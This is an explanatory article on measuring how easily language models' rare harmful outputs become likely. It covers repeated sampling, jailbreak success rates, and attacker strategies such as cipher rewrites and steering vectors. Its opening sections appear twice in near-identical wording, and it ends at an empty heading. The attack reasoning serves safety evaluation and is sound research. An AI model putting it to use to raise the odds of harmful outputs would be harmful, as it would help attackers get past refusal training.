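# The logarithmic derivative as a measure of how easily rare harmful outputs become likely

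## Rare harmful outputs and the question of scale

The logarithmic derivative of a quantity is its rate of change divided by its present size, so it measures proportional growth. A town of a thousand people and a city of a million that both grow by 2% a year have the same logarithmic derivative, although the town gains twenty people and the city twenty thousand. In language model safety research, the quantity of interest is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and for many requests this lowers the probability to one in ten thousand or one in a million. A change to the prompt or the model can raise it again. It is an open question whether the proportional increase in probability is a better guide than the absolute increase to how easily someone could make the harmful answer likely.

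No published study appears to have directly compared how well the two measures predict whether an attack will succeed. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from openly available models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by commercial standards.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its successive tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce an enormous number of different responses, each with its own probability. If the request is dangerous and the training has worked,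 nearly all of the probability is on refusals.

Someone has to sort the answers into harmful and harmless. For thousands of responses, researchers leave this to a judge: a classifier, usually a language model too, that reads the request and the response and returns a verdict. The harmful-output probability, written p, is the chance that the judge counts one sampled response to a given prompt as harmful. In symbols,

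p = Σ P(x | c) · h(x, c),

where c is the prompt, the sum runs over every possible response x, P(x | c) is the model's probability of producing x, and h(x, c) is 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 if not. The value of p before anyone alters the prompt or the model is the baseline probability. It depends on the judge as well as on the model, and a stricter judge gives a higher p for the same text.

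The probability p also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the software draws tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand, and lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already probable. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should yield the same response every time. That makes tests quick and repeatable, but a greedy response is a poor guide to p. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on an opening that leads to a refusal and 30% on an opening that leads to compliance. Greedy decoding returns the refusal every time, even though a user who samples at temperature 1 gets the harmful answer about three times in ten.

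A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with that model, defines the term similarly. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of requests, for which it obtains a harmful response. The two rates can differ greatly. For example, an attacker who gets ten tries at each request and succeeds exactly once on each has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

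VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments with a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success against every target, ten attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The lower observed rate at a hundred attempts suggests that the targets differed widely, with some failing after a few attempts and others almost never failing, though the attempts may also not have been independent if the attacker adapted between them.

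### Ten thousand answers to the same request

When p is small but not zero, a model that refuses a request will eventually answer it if someone keeps asking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often that happens. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests; one asks for help with an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details. They put these requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. For each request they generated one greedy response and 10,000 sampled responses at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million samples per model.

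The judge was a small language model that StrongREJECT's creators had fine-tuned to score responses. Its instructions tell it to play a malicious user who wants to carry out the request, and to grade how much the response would help. A response that warns about law or ethics but still gives useful information does not count as a refusal. The judge returns one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. They print two replies by Llama-3.1-8B to a request for a convincing fake passport. A refusal scored 0, while a reply that noted forgery is illegal and then gave general steps "for educational purposes" scored 0.75.

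The table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful response.

| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 | 27 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 | 60 |

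On a single greedy response, four of the five models look close to perfect. After 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had produced a harmful answer to roughly three requests in four. The last two columns already contain the difficulty with scale. Olmo-3-7B has the smallest rise in percentage points and the largest ratio, while Llama-3.2-1B has the largest rise in points and the smallest ratio. (Olmo's ratio rests on a greedy figure of 0.3%, which is one request out of 313, so a single extra failure would have halved it.)

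If a request has probability p of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 10,000 samples, that is about 10% for p = 0.00001, 63% for p = 0.0001, and close to certainty for p = 0.001. The 10,000-sample column is therefore a rough count of the requests with p above one in ten thousand. The other requests may still have a nonzero p, since 10,000 harmless responses in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a p of up to about 0.0003.

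Whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B is safer depends on how many times people will ask, and the same reading explains why. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but the order reversed past 1,000 samples. Llama presumably has fewer requests with a fairly high p and more with a p between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, which a short test would miss.

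Between the columns, the decoding method changes from greedy decoding to random sampling, and the number of responses rises from one to ten thousand. The switch in decoding may explain some of the jump, but it cannot explain most of it, because the number of requests with a harmful response kept rising for all five models as the number of samples grew.

Judge error is a more serious worry. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are fallible, and with 10,000 samples per request, one wrong verdict is enough to count a request as having produced a harmful output. A judge that mistook one refusal in 10,000 for help would flag about 63% of requests even if the model always refused. The Olmo-3-7B result is a partial check on this. If the judge's error rate were the same for every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests actually flagged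 for Olmo. An error rate that low could not produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge misreads Llama's refusals much more often because of how they are worded. I would be surprised if that explained the whole gap, but nobody has read the 3.1 million responses to check.

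## Rare harmful outputs and the question of scale

The logarithmic derivative of a quantity is its rate of change divided by its current size, so it measures proportional growth. If a town of a thousand people and a city of a million both grow by 2% a year, they have the same logarithmic derivative, although the town gains twenty people and the city twenty thousand. In language model safety research, the quantity of interest is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and for many requests this lowers the probability to one in ten thousand or one in a million. Changing the prompt or the model can raise it again. It is an open question whether the proportional increase is a better guide than the absolute increase to how easily someone could make the harmful answer likely.

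No published study appears to have directly compared how well the two measures predict whether an attack will succeed. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from openly available models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by commercial standards.

### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Each prompt therefore has a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible responses. If the request is dangerous and the training has worked, refusals have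 nearly all of the probability.

Someone has to sort the answers into harmful and harmless. For thousands of responses, researchers leave this to a judge: a classifier, usually a language model too, that takes in the request and the response and returns a verdict. The harmful-output probability, written p, is the chance that the judge counts one sampled response to a given prompt as harmful. In symbols,

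p = Σ P(x | c) · h(x, c),

where c is the prompt, the sum runs over every possible response x, P(x | c) is the model's probability of producing x, and h(x, c) is 1 if the judge classes x as harmful and 0 if not. The value of p before anyone alters the prompt or the model is the baseline probability. It depends on the judge as well as on the model, and a stricter judge gives a higher p for the same text.

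It also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the software draws tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already probable. At the extreme is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should yield the same response. This makes tests quick and repeatable, but a greedy response is a poor guide to p. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on an opening that leads to a refusal and 30% on an opening that leads to compliance. Greedy decoding returns the refusal every time, but a user who samples at temperature 1 gets the harmful answer about three times in ten.

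A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past refusal training and obtain harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, defines the term similarly. The usual score for a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of requests, for which it obtains a harmful response. These two rates can differ greatly. An attacker who tries each request ten times and succeeds exactly once on each has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

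VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported how often an automated tool built by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded in attacking Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. In coding environments, the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt on every target had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and about 99% with a hundred. The much lower observed rate at a hundred suggests that some targets were easy to attack successfully and others very hard, though an adaptive attacker's attempts may also not be independent.

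### Ten thousand answers to the same request

If p is small but not zero, a model that refuses a request will eventually answer it if someone keeps asking. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details. They gave these requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open models: Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Phi-4 from Microsoft and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. For each request, they generated one greedy response and 10,000 sampled responses at temperature 1, or about 3.1 million samples per model.

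The judge was a small language model that StrongREJECT's creators had fine-tuned for grading responses. It is prompted to act as a malicious user who wants to carry out the request, and to grade how much the response would help. A warning about law or ethics does not count as a refusal if the response also gives useful information. The judge returns one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. They print two replies by Llama-3.1-8B to a request for a convincing fake passport. The judge gave 0 to a reply that declined and 0.75 to one that noted forgery is illegal but then set out general steps, presented as educational.

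The table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew at least one harmful response.

| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples | Rise in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 | 27 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 | 60 |

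On a single greedy response, four of the five models look close to perfect. After 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had produced a harmful answer to roughly three requests in four. The last two columns already contain the difficulty with scale. Olmo-3-7B has the smallest rise in percentage points and the largest ratio, while Llama-3.2-1B has the largest rise in points and the smallest ratio. (Olmo's ratio rests on a greedy figure of 0.3%, which is one request out of 313, so a single extra failure would have halved it.)

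These shares can be related to p because the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 10,000 samples, that is about 10% for a request with p = 0.00001, 63% for p = 0.0001, and close to certainty for p = 0.001. The 10,000-sample column is therefore a rough count of the requests with p above 0.0001. The remaining requests could still produce harmful outputs, since 10,000 harmless responses in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a p of up to about 0.0003. To estimate smaller values, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws from an altered model that produces the harmful output more often and then corrects for the alteration.

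The same reading explains why the models' ranking changed with the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but past 1,000 samples the order reversed. Llama presumably has fewer requests with a fairly high p and more with a p between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, which a short test will usually miss. So which model is safer depends on how many times people will ask.

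Part of the jump may come from the switch to random sampling alone, because the two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of responses. The switch is unlikely to explain most of the jump, since the number of requests with a harmful response kept rising for all five models as the number of samples grew.

Judge error is a more serious worry. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are fallible, and with 10,000 samples per request, one wrong verdict is enough to flag a request as yielding a harmful output. A judge that mistook one refusal in 10,000 for help would flag about 63% of all requests through error alone. Olmo-3-7B's rate of 17.9% provides a partial check. If the judge's error rate were the same for every request, it could be no higher than about 2 in 100,000. An error rate that low could not produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless Llama words its refusals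 in a way that the judge mistakes for help far more often.

Probabilities this low matter because of volume. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which makes one harmful output a day on average. People send language models billions of queries daily. Most of those are innocent, and their p is presumably far lower than that of a StrongREJECT request. But a single determined user can also send many queries. If p is one in ten thousand, a script that repeats the request 10,000 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one harmful output.

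### What developers report

The system cards that developers publish with new models mostly report percentages over a set of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm requested. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where standing instructions accompany every conversation. Anthropic grades conservatively, flagging procedural detail in answers like one in which the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make injecting safer. The bare model's 5.33% failure rate is therefore not the share of harmful requests with which it fully helped.

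The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate" on difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its jailbreak measure is closer to repeated sampling. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

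A percentage over prompts is an average of many different values of p, and when each prompt gets one response, it is only a coarse estimate of that average. For example, Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub, a web page of model summaries, that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false voting information. Assume one response per request. If the average p across the 300 were one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no failures would still be about 74%. If it were one in a million, seeing no failures would be almost certain. The test result is therefore weak evidence for one rate over the other, yet a million requests of the same kind would produce about a thousand harmful answers at the first rate and about one at the second.

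Repeated attempts help, but an average across scenarios can still hide which ones the failures occur in. In a test of Claude Fable 5.1 operating a computer, Anthropic had Gray Swan's automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of 0.07%. The successes were in different scenarios, so the observed rate was 0.5% in each of those two, seven times the overall rate, and zero in the other twelve.

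OpenAI has also begun to forecast violation rates for ordinary traffic, and has had to weigh relative against absolute change in doing so. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final reply, and classified the results automatically. It expected about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. It also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% compared with the previous model, from 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. OpenAI called the relative increase notable, but judged that the absolute rate remained low and that the model's overall risk profile had not materially changed. The relative and absolute descriptions are both accurate. The increase of 0.02 percentage points amounts to two more turns with such content in every 10,000, or 20,000 more in every hundred million.

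Those figures describe a whole population of conversations. For a single prompt under attack, the contrast can be much sharper. Suppose a small edit to one prompt raises the probability of a harmful output from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and a small edit to another raises it from 0.10 to 0.15. The first edit multiplies the probability by 100 but adds less than 0.0001. The second multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 0.05, about 500 times as much. Which edit had the larger effect therefore depends on whether the change is measured as a ratio or a difference.

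## The logarithmic derivative and the measures it competes with

Ratios and differences compare the output's probability p before and after an edit. Derivatives describe the rate of change at the starting point and, like differences and ratios, can be absolute or relative. The absolute derivative is the rate at which p changes as someone alters the prompt or the model. The relative version, the log-derivative, is that rate divided by p, which equals the rate of change of the natural logarithm of p.

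Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, defined the log-derivative for rare events of any kind, such as an insurer's catastrophic loss or an overflowing queue. They start from a probability distribution with adjustable parameters, an event A that rarely happens, and a direction v in which the parameters might move. Their sensitivity index for the event is

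S = v · ∇ log P(A) = v · ∇P(A) / P(A).

The gradient ∇ lists the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and multiplying it by v combines these rates into a single rate of change in the direction v.

For a language model, A is the set of responses that the judge counts as harmful, so P(A) is the harmful-output probability p. The parameters can be any numbers that vary smoothly, such as the model's weights or the strength of a vector added to its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each token). If the index is 2 per unit of strength, increasing the strength by 0.01 multiplies p by about 1.02, whether p was one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

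A prompt's wording changes in discrete steps, so in this strict sense the probability of an output has no derivative with respect to wording. The finite counterpart is the log ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is measured in nats, and an increase of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.0001 is 4.6 nats, and a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is 0.41 nats.

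*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures in nats how easily a cue misleads a model on a physics problem. Each problem comes in several versions that differ only in a cue, such as an irrelevant variable, that an ideal solver would ignore. The sensitivity is the largest drop in the log probability of the correct answer from the base version to any other. For 12 of the 35 problems with an irrelevant variable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a sensitivity of at least 0.5 nats, so the probability of the correct answer fell by 39% or more. The study measures the probability of one known answer per problem, whereas p is the total probability of every harmful response the model could give.

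For harmful outputs, the comparison also needs a fixed judge that grades both sets of responses against the original request. Otherwise a rewording could change p by changing what counts as harmful, even if the model gave the same responses.

### An average over the harmful responses

Dupuis and colleagues also give the log-derivative a second form, which takes three steps to derive. Let P(x) be the probability of response x, and let every sum run over the harmful responses only, so that p = Σ P(x). Differentiating term by term gives

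∇p = Σ ∇P(x).

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log P(x) = ∇P(x) / P(x), so ∇P(x) equals P(x) · ∇ log P(x). Statisticians call ∇ log P(x) the score function. Substituting it and dividing both sides by p gives

∇ log p = Σ [P(x) / p] · ∇ log P(x).

Each fraction P(x) / p is the probability of response x given that the response is harmful, so the fractions add up to one. The log-derivative is therefore the average of the score function over the harmful responses, weighted by how often the model produces each one.

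Suppose a model has only two harmful responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.000008 and 0.000002, so p is 0.00001. A small steering move raises the log probability of the first at a rate of 3 and lowers that of the second at a rate of 2. The log-derivative is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, and the absolute derivative is 2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002. If both responses were a thousand times rarer but their log probabilities changed at the same rates, the absolute derivative would be a thousand times smaller and the log-derivative would still be 2.

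∇p contains the same tiny factor as p, so dividing by p does not automatically produce a huge number. Dupuis and colleagues expect the index to be of order one even for very rare events, and their main results are bounds on it that don't require simulating each event separately. They also use the fact that the score function averages to zero over all possible responses, which follows from the probabilities always adding up to one. A positive log-derivative therefore means that the change favours harmful responses over the model's responses in general.

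The score of a single response is a sum over its tokens, because the response's probability is a product of token probabilities. If refusals and compliant answers diverge in the first few words, most of the score may come from those words. Altering only how the model begins its reply could then change p substantially.

Researchers who train models to solve problems have derived the same identity for outputs they want more of. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive it for the set of correct answers to a question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states as a theorem that the gradient of the log probability of success is the average score over successful attempts. The algebra doesn't depend on what counts as success, so it also applies to harmful outputs such as usable phishing emails.

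### The cost in attempts

If someone sends the same prompt repeatedly, and each response is independently harmful with probability p, the first harmful response takes 1/p attempts on average. Raising log p by one nat therefore divides the expected number of attempts by e, and the logarithmic derivative of p is also the relative rate at which that number falls.

The edit that raises p from 0.000001 to 0.0001 cuts the expected number of attempts from 1,000,000 to 10,000. The edit that raises p from 0.10 to 0.15 cuts it from 10 to about 6.7. Cryptographers measure security on a similar scale, using the base-2 logarithm of an attack's running time divided by its probability of success. In those units, the first edit removes 6.6 bits of protection and the second removes 0.6. However, cryptographers take the minimum over all possible attacks, while 1/p is the expected number of attempts for only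 one attack, repeating a given prompt.

The expected number of attempts matters most to an attacker who can keep trying until something works. For an attacker with a limited number of attempts, the chance of getting at least one harmful response matters more. The table gives this chance before and after each edit.

| Attempts allowed | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% → 0.01% | 10% → 15% |
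| 10 | 0.001% → 0.1% | 65% → 80% |
| 100 | 0.01% → 1.0% | 99.997% → over 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% → 63% | about 100% → about 100% |

With one attempt or ten, the second edit helps the attacker far more. With a hundred, the first edit helps more, because the second prompt almost always succeeded at least once in a hundred attempts even before the edit. The relative measure is therefore a better guide to the threat from patient attackers than from people who give up after a few tries. A provider that suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests would push attackers towards the upper rows, which cover fewer attempts.

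An identity in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects the log-derivative to budgets of every size. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Taking the gradient of both sides shows that the log-derivative is the derivative of the chance of success in one attempt, plus half the derivative of the chance of at least one success in two attempts, plus a third of the derivative for three, and so on without end. The absolute derivative is only the first term, which makes up a fraction p of the total. That fraction is half when p is 0.5 and one millionth when p is 0.000001.

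Cutting the series off after T terms gives a compromise that ignores budgets above T. At p = 0.000001, the full log-derivative is a million times the absolute derivative, while the series cut off at T = 10,000 is only about 9,950 times the absolute derivative. Someone who doubts that any attacker would make a million attempts at one request could use the shorter series, but they would have to guess the attacker's budget to choose T.

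The expected number of attempts also has to be calculated separately for each prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated harmful-output probabilities in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* by expanding the likeliest continuations of each prompt into a tree and adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches. They found values of 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, although neither model gave a harmful response under greedy decoding. The reciprocals are 250 and about 5 attempts. But each value is presumably an average over the 100 requests in the test, and the reciprocal of an average probability can be far below the average number of attempts. For example, two prompts with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.002 also average 0.211, but they take about 2 and 500 attempts, an average of roughly 250 rather than 5.

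### Four slopes on one curve

Besides the absolute derivative, another alternative to the logarithmic derivative is the derivative of the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). It equals the absolute derivative divided by p(1 − p). A third alternative, the Fisher-scaled derivative, divides the absolute derivative by the square root of p(1 − p), which is the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome. It is named after Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a parameter can be estimated from one observation.

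The S-shaped logistic curve p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t could be the strength of a steering vector, allows a direct comparison of the measures. The log-odds of p equal t, so they rise at a rate of one everywhere on the curve. Real models need not follow this curve, which serves here only to apply the same steady push at three different baselines.

| Measure | Formula on the curve | p = 0.000001 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
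|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute derivative | p(1 − p) | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Log-derivative | 1 − p | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds derivative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher-scaled derivative | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.099 |

An operator who handles a fixed number of queries needs the absolute derivative, because multiplying it by the number of queries gives the change in the expected number of harmful outputs. Engineers use it in a similar way. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) computes how the probability that a system passes its failure threshold changes with a design parameter, to inform decisions about risk. At p = 0.000001, though, the absolute derivative is so small that the push seems to do almost nothing, even though the same push has a slope of 0.25 in the middle of the curve.

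The log-derivative reflects the full strength of the push when p is tiny but little of it when p is near 1, because p then has almost no room to grow in proportion. At p = 0.99, the share of safe responses is changing much faster in proportion, shrinking at a relative rate of 0.99. The log-odds derivative adds the relative growth of harmful responses to the relative shrinkage of safe ones, so it treats both ends of the scale alike. It is therefore better for comparing changes across the whole range from rare to near certain. For the rare outputs considered here, the two derivatives are practically equal.

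The Fisher-scaled derivative measures how easily a tester could detect a change in an output's probability. To detect a 10% relative rise from a known baseline of 0.5, at two standard errors, a tester needs about 400 samples. From a baseline of 0.000001, the same relative rise takes about 400 million. A low Fisher-scaled derivative therefore means that a test could easily miss the change. It does not mean that the output's probability is hard to raise.

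All four measures appear in language model training, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Davis and Recht show that several popular training methods perform gradient ascent on different increasing functions of p. The simplest method uses p itself. Training only on the model's own correct answers approximately uses log p. GRPO, a widely used method that divides rewards by their standard deviation, approximately uses the arcsine of the square root of p, whose slope is proportional to the Fisher-scaled derivative. Dividing by the variance instead would give roughly the log-odds.

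### One prompt or several

For a single prompt, the absolute derivative and the log-derivative give the same best steering direction. Among directions of the same size, the one that raises p fastest also raises log p fastest, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. Since p is positive, the division changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) proves a more general version for the training of reasoning models, covering objectives that depend on the model only through its probabilities for the possible answers. Four training methods, including GRPO, weight their updates differently but move in exactly the same direction for the correct answer. Davis and Recht make the same point about a training set with one question, where every increasing function of p gives the same optimization problem.

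The length of the gradient can still matter in practice, because a simple optimiser takes steps in proportion to it. On the logistic curve at p = 0.000001, with a step size of one, following the log-derivative moves t by almost one unit, compared with a millionth of a unit for the absolute derivative. Both steps are in the right direction, but an optimiser following the absolute derivative will take a very long time to reach a high p.

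With several prompts, the absolute and logarithmic derivatives can favor different steering directions. An attacker might want one steering vector that works on two requests, with p of 0.2 and 0.00001, and have two candidates. The first raises these probabilities at rates of 0.02 and 0.00001, and the second at rates of 0.01 and 0.00004. The absolute derivatives add up to about 0.020 for the first vector and 0.010 for the second, so the first looks twice as good. The log-derivatives add up to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the first and 0.05 + 4 = 4.05 for the second, so the second looks much better. The rankings differ because the rare request contributes almost nothing to the sums of absolute derivatives but nearly all of the sums of log-derivatives.

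The logarithmic and absolute derivatives can also rank two models differently, or the early and late stages of one change. On the logistic curve, the logarithmic derivative is highest at the start, while the absolute derivative peaks halfway up.

Some evidence suggests that the weighting matters when many prompts share one model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares training on p with training on log p for an image classifier that starts with a low success rate. Training on p made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image, while training on log p led to steady improvement. In another experiment, which trained a small model to navigate mazes, a method that approximates the log gradient did better with 4 attempts per maze than a method that follows the absolute gradient did with 128.

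Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any other function to p itself. They argue that a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of them by always answering correctly. They allowed that the choice could affect the course of training, which is where the later experiments found a difference, so the two papers conflict less than they first seem to. Neither paper is about harmful outputs. The experiments make it plausible that an attacker who trains one modification against many well-guarded requests would do better with relative weighting, but that would need to be tested directly.

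### Stages of a harmful answer

To produce a harmful answer, a model must understand the request, not refuse it, and be competent enough to give real help. Let a be the probability that it understands, b the probability that it does not refuse given that it understands, and c the probability that its help is good enough given both. Then the probability of a harmful answer is p = a · b · c. This holds even if the three events are not independent, because b and c are conditional on the earlier stages.

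The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log p = log a + log b + log c, so the log-derivative of p is the sum of the log-derivatives of the stages. Log ratios add in the same way.

Suppose a request has a = 0.9, b = 0.0001 and c = 0.5, so that p = 0.000045. An attacker rewrites it in a simple cipher. The model now refuses much less often, which raises b to 0.01, but it sometimes misreads the text, which lowers a to 0.6, and it gives worse answers, which lowers c to 0.3. As a result, p rises 40-fold to 0.0018. In nats, fewer refusals add 4.61, misreading subtracts 0.41 and worse answers subtract 0.51, for a total gain of 3.69. This breakdown shows a developer that the increase comes entirely from weaker refusals, and that p would rise further if the model were better at reading ciphers.

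The absolute change in p is harder to divide among the stages. The derivative of p is a′bc + ab′c + abc′, where primes mark derivatives, so each stage's contribution depends on the current values of the other two. This can be useful because it shows which stage is the bottleneck. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* lists several measures of how much a component matters to a system. One of them, which Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability. For the request above, the partial derivative of p is 0.45 with respect to b and 0.00005 with respect to a, so adding a percentage point to the probability of non-refusal raises p by 9,000 times as much as adding one to the probability of understanding. On the relative scale the stages look equal, since a 1% relative rise in any of them raises p by 1%.

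Both descriptions of the bottleneck are correct, but they define equal effort differently. If adding a percentage point is equally hard at every stage, the attacker should work on refusals alone. If raising a probability by 1% of its current value is equally hard at every stage, it makes no difference which stage the attacker works on. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the model and the attack.

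Log-derivatives add only for conditions that must all hold. If a harmful answer can take either of two forms, such as plain instructions or a story, the probabilities add instead, and the log-derivative of p is the average of the two log-derivatives, weighted by each form's share of p. If stories account for 1% of harmful answers, an edit that makes harmful stories ten times as likely raises p by only 9%.

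### Relative figures and alarm

A well-known objection to relative figures is that they can make a small risk sound alarming. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes a 1995 warning by the British Committee on Safety of Medicines that a new type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of thrombosis by 100%. In the underlying studies, cases had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. Gigerenzer argues that the absolute figures would not have caused such panic. A safety team could cause similar confusion by announcing a hundredfold rise in dangerous answers when the rate had gone from one in a billion to one in ten million.

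*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the BBC's news site that tested how readers interpret a relative risk given alone. Some readers of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment learned only that eating mushrooms was associated with a 50% lower risk. Others read that the risk was 9 in 100 instead of 19 in 100. Readers who saw only the 50% figure made median guesses of 9 and 17 in 100, close to the true values, but individual guesses were often far off, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher risk. The median error was zero among readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to remember them. Few people have any idea how often a language model answers a dangerous request, so guesses about that baseline would probably be worse.

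The objection holds for harm. Expected harm depends on how many people send the request, how large p is and how much damage each answer does, while the log-derivative measures only how easily p rises. A model can have a log-derivative of 2 when p is one in a trillion, and even a tenfold rise would leave the output too rare for anyone to see.

The pill is a poor comparison for how easily p rises, because the women who took it faced a fixed risk that nobody was working to increase. An attacker can repeat a prompt thousands of times, keep an edit that doubles p and look for another to add to it. Ten doublings in a row would raise p from 0.000001 to about 0.001. Whether edits accumulate like this has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the slope at the starting point. But the absolute size of the first doubling, one extra harmful answer per million, would not even suggest the possibility.

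Reporting the baseline probability alongside the log-derivative removes most of the risk of false alarm. Multiplying the two gives the absolute derivative, so there is no need to choose between the two derivatives. If the log-derivative is 2, p is growing by 0.000002 per unit of change at a baseline of 0.000001, and by 0.2 per unit at a baseline of 0.1.

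## Estimating relative change when harmful outputs almost never appear

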